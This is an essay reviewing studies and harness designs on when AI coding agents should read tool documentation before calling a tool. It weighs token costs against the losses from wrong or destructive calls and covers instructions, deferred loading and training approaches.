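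A whole task needs several look-ups. Han and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, adjust a simulation until it matched laboratory tests on sand. In the first ten minutes, the agent made 12 calls to the documentation tools, which returned 12,882 tokens.

Between look-ups, the agent ran 18 small trials, mostly on models of one or two particles. Five returned errors, and the agent had not checked the documentation before running four of them. For example, it tried to get a wall's velocity with `w.velocity()`, which does not exist, then listed the wall's methods and found `w.vel()`. It corrected every error in the next trial. Reading might have prevented these errors, but a failed trial on two particles wastes so little that guessing was reasonable.

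A wrong call does more harm when attempts are limited. Han and colleagues gave a similar task to seven models, with three sessions each and at most 12 submissions per session. Twenty of the 21 sessions succeeded. The one that failed, a session with Kimi K3, was also the only one in which the agent never opened the documentation. The agent used five of its 12 submissions on wrong calls before it produced its first result. The other two Kimi K3 sessions made four and seven look-ups and succeeded.

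Han and colleagues conclude that reading reduced wrong calls for this model. One session is weak evidence that reading determined whether the agent succeeded, because the agent still had seven submissions left and four of the other models never needed more than seven. Reading also did not prevent every mistake. The agent used an argument of the wrong type or a nonexistent name in seven sessions, and it had consulted the documentation in six of them.

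### Savings from deferred loading and subagents

The manual for PFC's command language contains 241,283 tokens, so the 3,381-token search covered about 1.4% of it. Han and colleagues could instead have declared every command as a separate tool, but thousands of descriptions would have filled the context. Compared with loading those descriptions, look-ups would save less than the 98.6% they save compared with reading the full manual, because the descriptions are shorter, but the saving would still be large.

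Suppose a server offers 83 tools, each with a 300-token description. Loading all the descriptions puts 24,900 tokens in the context. With deferred loading, the harness shows a 20-token summary of each tool, and the agent opens only the full descriptions it needs. If it opens three, the total is 2,560 tokens, about a tenth as much, but the agent needs extra steps to find and open them.

The short summaries also add up. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@SKILLS*, measured between 50 and 280 tokens of description per installed skill, which the model receives with every message. Twenty skills would add 1,000 to 5,600 tokens each time. Skill writers also pad descriptions with instructions about when to open the skill, and Yin and colleagues estimate that these descriptions use about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones. Some of the researchers work at SylphAI, whose product uses the alternative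 they propose, in which a skill takes up no space in the prompt until someone refers to it.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared agents that were given different tools for working on ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT support; GitLab, which hosts software projects; and ERPNext, which handles business records such as orders and invoices. One set of agents had an MCP server with a long list of specific tools. Another had a single general tool that could send any request to the platform. These agents had no descriptions of individual operations and relied on what they remembered or could discover.

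| Platform | Tools on the MCP server | Cost per task with those tools (Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.6) | Cost per task with one general tool (Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | $0.76 / $0.66 | $0.17 / $0.22 |
| GitLab | 81 | $0.48 / $0.90 | $0.17 / $0.31 |
| ERPNext | 7 | $0.14 / $0.17 | $0.11 / $0.25 |

The general tool was much cheaper on the two platforms with long tool lists. On ERPNext, with only seven tools to describe, it was slightly cheaper with Sonnet and more expensive with Opus. These results are consistent with the descriptions being a large part of the cost, but they can't account for the whole difference. The ServiceNow server lacked the tools for 210 of the 330 tasks, so some of the money went on attempts that could not succeed.

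A harness can also keep documentation out of the main context by having a second agent read it. Lei and colleagues did this in MarkovSim, a harness that builds engineering simulations in the program Abaqus. When the main agent has a question about a command, a subagent searches the manual in its own context and returns only the command's signature, a minimal example and their location in the manual. The harness then discards the rest of the search.

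The main agent's context stayed below 55,000 tokens in all 18 test runs, although the runs lasted from about 500 to more than 1,100 model calls. This was mostly because MarkovSim rebuilds the context at fixed points in the work. Lei and colleagues did not measure the subagent's contribution separately. Their context figures exclude the subagent's calls, but the user still pays for everything it reads.

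MarkovSim's main agent does not read about a tool before first using it. It writes each script from memory and can question the subagent only at the checking stage, once an error has appeared. This order is sensible because the script runs on a temporary copy of the model, so a failed call does little harm. However, it does not protect against silent errors. In one of the two failed runs, a result with the wrong sign passed every check.

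### What a wrong call costs

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 120,801 calls from 4,398 trajectories of coding agents and found that 9,595 (7.9%) rested on a false assumption about the environment. In one case, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file by putting those numbers after the search term. The command takes a file name in that position, so it looked for a file called "100".

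The trajectories come from a public collection of runs by SWE-agent, a 2024 harness, on problems in Python projects. Shan and colleagues report the harness and outcomes for their sample but not the models, so the 7.9% is weak evidence of the error rate of current models. They also kept one run per problem and outcome, which left far more failures than successes in the sample. False assumptions affected 8.2% of calls in the failed runs and 6.2% in the successful ones.

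Most of these errors had nothing to do with how a tool works. The last column of the table is inferred from the categories.

| False assumption about | Share of errors | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Files, paths and the working folder | 43.3% | Listing the folder |
| Imports and packages | 24.5% | Listing the installed packages or reading the project's code |
| Symbols and APIs | 17.5% | Reading the API's documentation or source |
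| The schema of a tool call | 12.7% | Reading the tool's description |
| The state of the editor | 2.0% | Checking which file is open |
| Dependency or runtime versions | 0.04% | Checking the version |

Reading about the tool would mainly help with errors involving symbols, APIs and schemas, which together make up about 30% of the total. That figure may overstate the benefit, because some of the symbols belonged to the project the agent was repairing. The schema errors were concentrated in 101 trajectories, with about 12 in each. Reading the tool's description once might have prevented a dozen errors in one of these trajectories, unless the agent already had the description and ignored it.

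Shan and colleagues measured how many steps and tokens agents needed to recover from their first wrong command in 1,606 episodes. In 1,120 of them, the agent got the intended command to work, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. These recoveries used 39.3 million tokens in total, a mean of about 35,100, so some took many more tokens than the median. In the other 30.3% of episodes, the agent never got the command to work and failed the task after a median of 18 more steps, though the wrong command may not have been the reason.

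These figures leave out calls that the harness rejected, which include all the schema errors. Shan and colleagues excluded them because agents rarely repeat the same editor command after a rejection, so there was no clear point of recovery to measure.

An agent can avoid some of these losses without reading anything. StateMirror, a program by Shan and colleagues, identifies the conditions a proposed call depends on, such as the existence of a file or function, and checks them before the call runs. The check uses no tokens and takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds, similar to the 2.55 milliseconds of Althoubi's command verifier. If a condition isn't met, StateMirror reports it to the agent.

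In a test on 79 tasks with errors of this kind, StateMirror reduced token use by 11.8% and running time by 15.8%, while the agents solved about as many tasks as before. This shows roughly how much money preventing failed calls can save. If reading adds much more than 12% to the tokens of a similar task, it probably costs more than those errors do. StateMirror found only 72% of the errors in a separate test, so a perfect method would save somewhat more. The comparison also leaves out calls that succeed but do harm, which StateMirror is not designed to catch.

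### When reading pays

Four quantities decide whether an agent should read before a call:

- *c* is the cost of reading.
- *p* is the chance that the call would be wrong without reading.
- *r* is the share of those errors that reading prevents.
- *L* is the average loss when the call is wrong.

An agent that does not read can expect to lose *p* × *L*. An agent that reads pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* on the errors that reading does not prevent. Reading is therefore cheaper when

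*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*

The look-up takes 4,291 tokens, and recovering from an error takes a median of 22,400. Reading before a single call therefore saves tokens on average only if the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, multiplied by the share of errors that reading prevents, is above 4,291 / 22,400, or about 0.19. If reading prevents four errors in five, the guess has to be wrong more than about 24% of the time. Strictly, an expected loss should use the mean recovery of 35,100 tokens, which lowers the threshold from 0.19 to about 0.12.

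One reading can also serve many calls. At Shan and colleagues' average rates, 7.9% of calls are wrong and about 30% of those errors concern APIs or schemas, so the chance of such an error is about 2.4% per call. If reading prevents all of them (*r* = 1), it saves about 540 tokens per call, so after about eight calls it has saved as many tokens as the look-up used. With the mean loss, this takes five calls.

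The result is very different when a wrong call can destroy data. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 10 million tokens, an invented figure that covers restoring a database and the business lost in the meantime. The threshold for *p* × *r* is then about 0.0004. Even if unclear documentation meant that reading it prevented only one error in ten, reading first would be worthwhile as long as more than about one call in 230 was wrong.

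These numbers come from different programs, models and tasks, and serve only to illustrate the rule. They may not measure the same thing. Three steps seldom produce 22,400 tokens of new text, so Shan and colleagues' figure probably includes the history that the harness resends at each step. Han and colleagues' figure covers only the text that the documentation tools returned. If each of the browsing agent's three calls also included about 7,500 tokens of history, the look-up would use about 26,700 tokens.

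| Loss from a wrong call | Threshold for *p* × *r*, counting only the text | Threshold for *p* × *r*, counting the history too |
|---|---|---|
| 22,400 tokens (median recovery) | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 35,100 tokens (mean recovery) | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 10 million tokens (lost data, invented) | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

Since *p* × *r* can't exceed 1, a threshold of 1.19 means that reading before a single harmless call is never worthwhile, even if the guess is certain to be wrong. The number of calls rises from eight to about 50. Whether reading is worthwhile for harmless calls therefore depends on how one measures the resources used and on how many calls the reading will serve. For destructive calls, reading is worthwhile by either measure unless an error is very unlikely.

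This is useful because an agent that can't judge *p* well can usually still tell whether an operation deletes, sends or spends something. If the operation does, reading first will normally be the better choice, even based on a poor estimate of *p*.

Silent errors belong with the errors that take a lot of work to fix, because someone has to redo all the later work they affected. The recovery figures leave this work out, since they cover only errors that produced a visible sign.

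The rule also covers documentation that causes more errors than it prevents. In that case, *r* is negative, and reading adds errors as well as using tokens.

### Documentation for ERPNext and ServiceNow

Bechard and colleagues tested whether documentation helps agents that have a terminal and write their own requests to a platform. The agents attempted 729 tasks, once without documentation and once with the platform's official documentation stored as local files. They chose how much of it to read.

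| Model and platform | Success without documentation | Success with documentation | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, ServiceNow | 73.6% | 67.3% | $0.78 | $1.10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, GitLab | 76.5% | 79.1% | $0.28 | $0.48 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ERPNext | 67.6% | 72.3% | $0.46 | $0.47 |
| Opus 4.6, ServiceNow | 79.1% | 81.2% | $1.94 | $1.60 |
| Opus 4.6, GitLab | 80.2% | 78.7% | $0.50 | $0.71 |
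| Opus 4.6, ERPNext | 76.8% | 76.3% | $0.72 | $0.99 |

Documentation improved Sonnet's performance on ERPNext at almost no extra cost, but on ServiceNow it reduced performance and raised the cost by 41%. After comparing the runs, Bechard and colleagues attribute the difference to how the documentation is organised. Each ERPNext page describes one type of record, its fields and how to create it, which is close to what an agent needs for a request. The pages also give the internal names of record types, some of which the agent could not have found by exploring the platform.

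ServiceNow's documentation has about 61,000 pages, mostly for people who use the website. Its API pages list every operation without indicating which one suits a common task. Agents that read them chose needlessly complicated methods and used many of their calls on searching. Terminal agents averaged 8.8 to 14.5 tool calls per task, depending on the platform and model, so even three calls to read documentation would add considerably to the total.

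Opus does not follow this pattern. Its success rate rose slightly on ServiceNow and hardly changed on ERPNext. Bechard and colleagues write that documentation added cost on ServiceNow with both models, but their figures show that cost fell by 18% with Opus. Chance could explain much of this variation. Each success rate has a standard error of two to three points or slightly more, so Sonnet's gain of 4.7 points on ERPNext could be due to chance, and the evidence for its loss of 6.3 points on ServiceNow is only somewhat stronger.

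Familiarity could also explain why Sonnet gained on ERPNext. ServiceNow and GitLab are widely used, so the models may have learned their APIs in training, whereas ERPNext is less common. In the rule, *p* would then be higher for ERPNext, and reading could prevent more errors. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of documentation quality.

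Wrong calls were common in these environments but seldom decided whether a task succeeded. In the main runs, which covered four models and provided no documentation, the platforms rejected 31% of the terminal agents' attempts to change something. The agents usually tried again and succeeded. On ServiceNow, Sonnet met API errors about as often in the tasks it completed as in those it failed. Preventing such errors would save some tokens but would not raise the success rate much.

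Short notes helped more for their cost than the full documentation did. In another experiment, Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet keep notes on what it learned and carry them from task to task. The cost per task fell by 43.7% on ServiceNow and 23.9% on ERPNext, and success rates rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points. On GitLab, the agent wrote only two notes and the cost rose slightly. The agent needed one or two calls to check the notes, which mostly covered pitfalls and field names. One note recorded that the ERPNext setting `so_required` means the opposite of what its name suggests, so an agent that relied on the name would have made a silent error.

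Each platform's tasks ran once in a fixed order, so the size of these savings depends partly on which tasks came first. The result still fits the rule, because the agent explored an operation once and then used a short summary many times.

### Documentation and skills at Wix

*We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, from the website-building company Wix, compares reading material for agents. The tasks were building extensions with Wix's command-line tools and writing scripts for its web API. Some agents had Wix's ordinary documentation, others had a corrected version, and others had skills written by Wix teams. Every agent had something to read, so the runs don't test whether reading is better than guessing.

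For the command-line tasks, correcting the documentation raised the completion rate from 67% to 87% and reduced token use by 35%. Wix's writers made small corrections, adding a missing method call to an example, making field names consistent and inserting an installation step that agents kept overlooking. Better text thus lowered *c* and probably raised *r*. The completion rates are less reliable than the token counts because Wix asked each agent to judge its own work.

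The corrected documentation also led to better results than the skills on these tasks, with 85% completion against 78% and 10% fewer tokens. The agent used 30% to 50% fewer tokens with skills that matched the current product than with the documentation, but small mistakes in other skills cancelled this saving. One skill included instructions to build a component with a different library from the one the project used. The agent built it, discovered the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than with the corrected documentation. In another case, a missing export declaration in an example increased token use by 39%.

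Agents with skills and agents with documentation each completed 80% of the API tasks. The agents with skills used 29% fewer tokens, but those with documentation finished 31% faster and took 33% fewer turns. An agent that fetched a documentation page got the description, parameters and examples together, whereas Wix's MCP server returned them over several calls. A user waiting for the result might prefer that the agent read the longer documentation page.

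## Instructions and interfaces that make agents read first

Even good documentation doesn't help if the agent never opens it. A developer who wants an agent to read about a tool can write an instruction, keep a list of the documentation in the agent's context, or use a harness that partly determines whether the agent reads. The table starts with the method that leaves the agent the most choice.

| Method | Example | What the agent still decides |
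|---|---|---|
| A general rule | Find out missing details instead of guessing | Whether anything is missing, and where to look |
| A rule that names the source | Run `--help` before using a new command | Whether the rule applies, and whether to follow it |
| An index always in view | A list of documentation files in AGENTS.md | Which files to open, if any |
| A description the harness holds back | The agent has to search for a tool before calling it | Which tool to load, and how to use it |
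| A check by the harness | The harness checks each command before running it | How to respond if the check finds a problem |

### General rules

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers sample text for making Claude act without waiting to be asked. The text tells the model to infer what the user wants and proceed, using tools "to discover any missing details instead of guessing". OpenAI's current prompting guidance leaves more room for guessing. It recommends telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on.

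An agent could follow both pieces of advice by guessing only when someone can undo the result. But it may have to read about the tool to learn whether that is possible, and the help text may not be enough, as with `recordkeep purge`.

A general rule also depends on the agent noticing that it lacks information. Xu and colleagues' agents, for example, sometimes chose a priority number without looking up what it meant, and a rule against guessing would help only if they recognised that they were guessing.

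Lee and colleagues plan to test a rule of this kind in their study of skills. In one condition, they will add the sentence "Collect all the relevant information about this before acting" to the task. They will run each condition ten times for every task and combination of model and harness, so a single comparison can detect only differences of 40 percentage points or more.

How strongly a prompt should require an agent to read first depends on the model, and can change from one version to the next. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, reproduces a sample rule that requires Claude Opus 4.5 to always read the relevant files before proposing an edit, because that model could explore too little. Anthropic warns that its successor, Opus 4.6, can explore too much, and advises developers to tone down prompts that encourage thoroughness.

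### Rules that name the source

gptme's *Check CLI --help Before Reading Source Code* is a standing rule for an open-source agent that works in the terminal. When the agent is about to use a command it has not run before, it should run the command with `--help`, then do the same for the subcommand it needs. It should look for useful flags such as `--dry-run` and turn to the source code only after that. In the rule's example, the help for a to-do program reveals options for editing a task, so the agent does not need to write its own script to change the underlying file.

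This order is meant to save time, and for most commands it probably does. But if a command deletes something and its help text doesn't make clear what it will delete, the agent should look further.

Some developers also write help specifically for agents. Entire (2026) added a command, `entire agent-help`, to its command-line program for coding projects. It lists the commands for common tasks, and the agent can then look up a command's exact options. Entire had previously put this guidance in skills, but had to keep updating them as the commands changed. The program now generates the guide itself, so the guide always matches the installed version. It shows only the features available in the current project. Entire expects this to save tokens but gives no figures. The agent still has to know that the command exists and decide to run it.

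*Introducing MCP CLI* (philschmid, 2026) describes `mcp-cli`, a program that lets an agent use MCP servers from the terminal. The post puts a three-step procedure in the agent's system prompt: list the servers, inspect the tool's schema with `info`, then run the tool with `call`. In the post's example, this reduces the tool descriptions loaded at the start from about 47,000 tokens to about 400. But the procedure doesn't make `call` depend on `info`, so the agent can skip the schema, which an ordinary MCP client would have provided automatically.

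Agents often follow instructions about tools. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 438 tasks with and without instruction files. The agents used the Python installer uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, which could explain part of the difference. But on the same tasks, agents used uv and project-specific tools more with the file than without it.

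An instruction to use a particular installer may be easier to follow than one to read about a tool before using it. The agent has to install the package somehow, but it can call a tool without reading about it first.

### CodeCompass: an instruction that agents often ignored

Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, tested an instruction to consult a source before acting. The source was CodeCompass, an MCP server that takes a file's name and lists the files connected to it, such as those that import it. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, worked on 30 tasks in a small Python web application. The prompt told it to call CodeCompass on the main file first and to read every file on the list before editing anything. CodeCompass describes the project's code rather than another tool, but the instruction has the same form as a rule to read the documentation first.

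In 51 of the 88 trials (58%), the agent never called the tool. Whether it called the tool depended heavily on the type of task. The scores in the table are the average share of required files that the agent opened or edited.

| Where the required files were | Trials that called the tool | Score with the tool available | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword search would find them | 6 of 27 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
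| Chains of imports led to them | 0 of 30 | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| The dependency was hidden from keyword searches | 31 of 31 | 99.4% | 76.2% |

In earlier trials on the hidden-dependency tasks, the agent called the tool in 30 of 35. Paipuru then put a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, because language models tend to neglect the middle of a long text. With the revised prompt, the agent called the tool in all 31 trials, and the average score on these tasks rose from 96.6% to 99.4%.

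The revision may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Chance could explain a difference of five trials, and the revision changed both the content of the prompt and the position of the instruction. Paipuru also reports the improvement only for tasks where the agent already called the tool most of the time.

Trials in which the agent called the tool scored 99.5% on average, compared with 80.2% for the rest. This does not show that calling the tool caused the higher score, because the two groups had different tasks. Hidden-dependency tasks made up 31 of the 37 trials with a call and none of the 51 without one. Thirty of those 51 were on the import-chain tasks, where scores were lowest, and the data can't show how the tool would have affected them.

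Comparing trials within one type of task removes some of this problem but leaves very few trials. For the keyword tasks, the published averages imply that the six trials with a call scored about 100% and the 21 without one about 86%. But the six may have been on easier tasks.

Comparing the same tasks with and without access to CodeCompass is more informative. On the hidden-dependency tasks, access and the instruction that came with it raised the score by 23.2 points. However, the score counts opened files, and the prompt told the agent to open every file the tool listed, so an agent that obeyed was almost certain to score well. The score does not measure whether the resulting code worked.

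Paipuru suggests that the agent skips the tool when an ordinary search seems good enough. But ordinary search was not enough on the import-chain tasks, where the agent missed almost a quarter of the required files. As with the priority numbers, the agent may have had no sign that anything was missing.

### Vercel's skill and documentation index

An instruction worked much better in a test Vercel published in January 2026 as *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The tasks required functions introduced in Next.js 16, such as `connection()` and `forbidden()`, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Vercel put the Next.js 16 documentation in a skill and checked whether the agent's code built, passed lint (an automatic style and error check), and passed behavioural tests.

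| What the agent had | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| The skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| The skill and an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without an instruction, the agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and the pass rate was the same as with no documentation. When Vercel instructed the agent in AGENTS.md to explore the project's structure first and then open the skill before writing code, the agent opened it in more than 95% of cases.

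The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel wrote "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, followed its examples closely and overlooked features of the project. In one task, it wrote the page correctly but left out a necessary change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first, it did both.

A likely explanation is that an agent already familiar with the project can look in the documentation for what the project needs. But the two instructions differ in forcefulness as well as order, and Vercel gives only one example and no separate pass rates. The result is a reason to specify when the agent should read, but it doesn't prove that the word "must" does harm.

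For the last test, Vercel stored the documentation as files in the project and listed their names in AGENTS.md, which the harness includes in the context at every turn. The list was about 40KB at first, and Vercel compressed it to 8KB without lowering the pass rate.

### What the index result can support

Vercel attributes the perfect score mainly to the agent having no decision to make, because the information is already in front of it. That is only partly true, because the compressed index contains the names and locations of files, and the agent still has to choose a file and open it. Vercel does not report how often agents opened one. The agent may have learned that a new function existed just from seeing the file names.

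The index also came with an instruction to look things up instead of relying on memory: "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning for any Next.js tasks." Vercel did not test the index and the instruction separately, so either could account for much of the improvement.

A skill's name and description are always in the context too, and their wording can make a large difference by itself. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), agents not instructed to open a skill did so in none of 75 runs with its original description, but in 60 of 75 after an automatic optimiser had rewritten the skill and its description. They opened a skill that the same optimiser had rewritten for a different benchmark in only two of 75 runs. Vercel might have achieved some of its improvement by rewriting the skill's description.

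The model may matter just as much, but Vercel does not name the one it used. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* notes that Vercel's chart labels the winning column "Claude.md", which suggests Vercel used Claude Code but does not identify the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), two models ran in the same harness, Codex CLI, with the same 83 skills. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not open any.

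Vercel doesn't give the number of runs either, although it mentions retries to rule out random variation. All the percentages in the table match whole numbers of tasks out of 19. If there were 19 tasks with one result each, the agent with the index passed nine more than the agent with no documentation, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It passed only four more than the agent with the skill and an instruction, and that difference could be due to chance.

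The 56% probably comes from a different set of runs, because no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage. Vercel reports the figure before explaining that it had replaced its earlier tests, which had ambiguous prompts and focused on functions the models already knew. If the 56% comes from those tests, skipping the skill was sometimes reasonable.

Even a larger version of this test would provide little evidence about preventing harm, because the agent was writing code for a framework and a mistake showed up as a failed build or test. The result supports putting an index of version-matched documentation in the instruction file when a project uses functions that are newer than the model, but it does not show that an agent with an index would read about a deletion command before running it.

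### Tools that the agent has to look up before calling

With deferred loading, a harness can make reading a normal step on the way to a call. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents the sequence for developers who use Claude through its API:

1. The developer sends the API the full definition of every tool and marks some of them as deferred.
2. The API leaves the deferred tools out of the model's context. The model sees only a search tool and the tools that the developer did not defer.
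3. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model has no weather tool in view, so it searches for "weather". The search covers the names and descriptions of tools and of their arguments.
4. The API returns references to the matching tools, up to five by default.
5. Before the model continues, the API replaces each reference with the tool's full definition. The model now sees that `get_weather` requires a location and accepts Celsius or Fahrenheit.
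6. The model calls `get_weather`, and the developer's program runs it and returns the result.

The definition stays in the conversation, so the model can call the tool again without another search. The same requirement applies to Claude Code's deferred tools, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

A model has to weigh an instruction to read first against everything else in the prompt. With a tool search interface, it normally can't call a tool without searching first, because it doesn't know the tool's name or arguments. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra search is a trade-off. If the search finds nothing, the API returns an empty list, and the agent has to try other search terms or find another way to do the task.

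The method puts the definition in the context, but the model can still overlook a rule in it, and the definition may not mention side effects. The documentation describes how the API hides deferred tools, but it doesn't describe a check that rejects calls to tools the model has not looked up. An optional strict mode forces calls to match the developer's schemas, but it uses the full list of tools, including the deferred ones. A model that remembered or guessed a hidden tool's name might therefore be able to call it.

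The terminal is a more important gap. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, uses tool search by default for supported models with enough connected tools, but built-in tools such as `bash`, which runs terminal commands, are always available. The terminal is also always available in Nous Research's Hermes. An agent in either harness can therefore run an unfamiliar program that deletes files without first looking anything up, though it may have to look up an MCP tool that fetches the weather.

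A harness could extend the requirement to the terminal by refusing the first use of each unfamiliar subcommand and returning its documentation instead. The agent would lose one step and could then repeat or correct the call. The harness would need stored manual pages or a list of programs with safe help flags, because requesting help from an unknown program can have side effects. It would also need to track what the model has received, which OpenCode's edit tool appears not to do.

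### Letting the harness look things up

A harness can also do the checking itself, as with Althoubi's verifier and StateMirror. Both work whether or not the agent would have checked, but they let through valid commands with harmful effects.

The harness can instead supply information before the agent starts. Paipuru tested this in a third set of trials, in which a program ranked the project's files by how well they matched the words of the task and put the top ten in the prompt. The agent didn't have to remember to call a tool or follow an instruction to get them. On the import-chain tasks, it found 85.1% of the required files, compared with 76.4% when it had CodeCompass but never called it. On the hidden-dependency tasks, it found only 78.2%, because a search for matching words can't find a file that shares no words with the task.

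Supplying information this way is therefore reliable only for what the harness can find. For tools, this is easiest when the task names the command or the project uses a fixed set of commands, because the harness can then insert the right help text. It is harder when the agent chooses a program partway through the work.

Paipuru concludes that developers should build the look-up into the workflow. They could use an API setting that forces the model to call a particular tool first, or have one agent map the dependencies before another edits anything. Either method would ensure a look-up at the start, but the agent could still look up the wrong thing or, an hour later, need an operation that the look-up didn't cover.

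### Needless reading of familiar tools

A fixed rule to read before every first use would make an agent open the manual even for a simple command such as `git status`. An archived post in the newsletter The Code objects to a similar rule for code editing. It says that requiring an agent to read a stack of documents before every edit is excessive when the task is to fix a typo, and argues that GPT-6 Astra can work out what it needs to read. It adds that people working on the same project may use different models, so an instruction that helps a weaker model can hinder a stronger one.

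Some evidence suggests that instruction files can make agents do unnecessary work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by language models raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, without a significant effect on success. Agents with these files searched more, read more files and ran more tests. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the context. Files written by developers also increased the cost, and raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

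*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no improvement in correctness from general instruction files in three Python projects, although its tests could have missed a gain as large as 10 to 15 points. One way of presenting the files did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite, so instructions can save work as well as add to it.

Model developers have been removing fixed rules. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt contains phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", which developers wrote for models that used tools too rarely. Anthropic suggests instead describing when the tool is useful. In July 2026, it reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

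These findings are good reasons not to require reading before every call, but much weaker reasons to drop the requirement for destructive calls. They all come from coding work, where an agent can usually correct a mistake, and one deleted database in several thousand tasks would barely change an average success rate. Anthropic advises against overly strict skills but makes an exception for "highly important areas".

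Lee and colleagues' study should show how much needless reading a stronger instruction causes. They will compare no instruction with "Use skills where relevant", "You must use available skills" and an instruction that names the skill. They will test each once with a relevant skill available and once with only irrelevant ones. If the stronger wording makes the agent open skills more often, and by the same amount in both situations, the agent is obeying the instruction without judging whether the skill is useful.

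A rule that depends on familiarity, like the one in *Help Me*, can avoid much of the waste, but it should also have triggers that don't rely on the agent's confidence. 1MCP, which gives agents command-line access to MCP servers, tells them to inspect the tools again when information is missing, when the server's capabilities change or after a relevant failure. Deferred loading handles familiarity differently. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most used tools loaded from the start, so the agent has their descriptions in context without searching for them.

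Possible harm is a better condition for the calls that matter most, because the break-even rule favours reading before a destructive call even when an error is unlikely. An instruction file could combine the two conditions:

```
Before you first use a command or tool operation in a session:
- If it can delete, overwrite, send or spend, read the documentation
  for that exact operation, even if you think you know it.
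- If the documentation does not say what else will change or whether
  anyone can undo it, read the source code or ask the user.
- If it makes any other change, read first unless you have already
  seen its documentation in this session.
- If it only retrieves information, go ahead. Read the documentation
  if the call fails or the result looks wrong.
```

Nobody has tested this wording, and CodeCompass suggests that an agent may ignore even an explicit instruction. A harness could enforce the first condition for MCP tools by holding back any tool without a trusted read-only label until the model has received the tool's documentation. For terminal commands, the harness would have to recognise dangerous ones from their text. It could use a list to catch `rm` or `recordkeep purge`, but would miss a script with a harmless name that deletes files.

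## Training agents to read first

Instructions and harness rules work only where someone has added them. Training could make reading a habit that an agent keeps in any harness and with any prompt. But ordinary training can weaken the habit, because reading takes extra steps and often doesn't change the result.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained agents to read about an unfamiliar tool before using it. Recent experiments have trained agents in related behaviours, such as checking finished work, testing a file's format, calling tools more often and leaving users' data alone. None measured whether agents read about a tool before first using it, so any conclusions about that from these experiments are inferences.

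Earlier research mostly taught models simply to call tools. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) place *Screenshots or Tools?* in a line of work that includes Toolformer (2023), Gorilla (2024) and ToolLLM (2024), which covers more than 16,000 real APIs. In one version of Gorilla, a search program put the relevant documentation in the prompt, so the model practised using documentation but not deciding when to open it.

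### Imitating agents that read

In imitation learning, developers collect trajectories from a teacher, usually a stronger model, and train a student model to produce the teacher's next action at each step. If the teacher runs `--help` before each new command, the student becomes more likely to do the same.

Training by imitation can also remove the habit of reading first. A teacher model that can already use a program well will call it without reading the documentation, and a student model that copies those calls learns to skip the documentation even for programs it can't use as well. Keeping only short, successful trajectories would make this worse, because it would discard many look-ups and keep the lucky guesses.

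*SENTINEL* (2026) points out another weakness. The student learns from situations that another model's actions produced, so it gets no practice with the situations its own mistakes lead to.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem when training agents to check finished work. The student model worked on a task until it had a complete solution. A stronger model then took over, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any errors and check again. The researchers kept the successful runs, deleted the instruction, and trained the student only on the stronger model's part.

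Three models trained this way solved 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points more tasks on a benchmark of terminal work. They also scored 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than models that imitated the teacher's whole trajectory. Whole-trajectory imitation markedly reduced performance on a different benchmark, and the new method avoided this.

Developers could adapt the method to teach reading by having the teacher take over just before the student's first call to an unfamiliar tool. The teacher would be instructed to read the documentation, and deleting that instruction before training would teach the student to read unprompted. Developers would need to check more than whether a run succeeded, because a run can succeed even if the teacher reads the wrong page or its command damages something that nobody checks.

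### A reward with a small charge for reading

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. This doesn't require demonstrations, so its effect on whether the agent reads first depends on how the attempts are scored.

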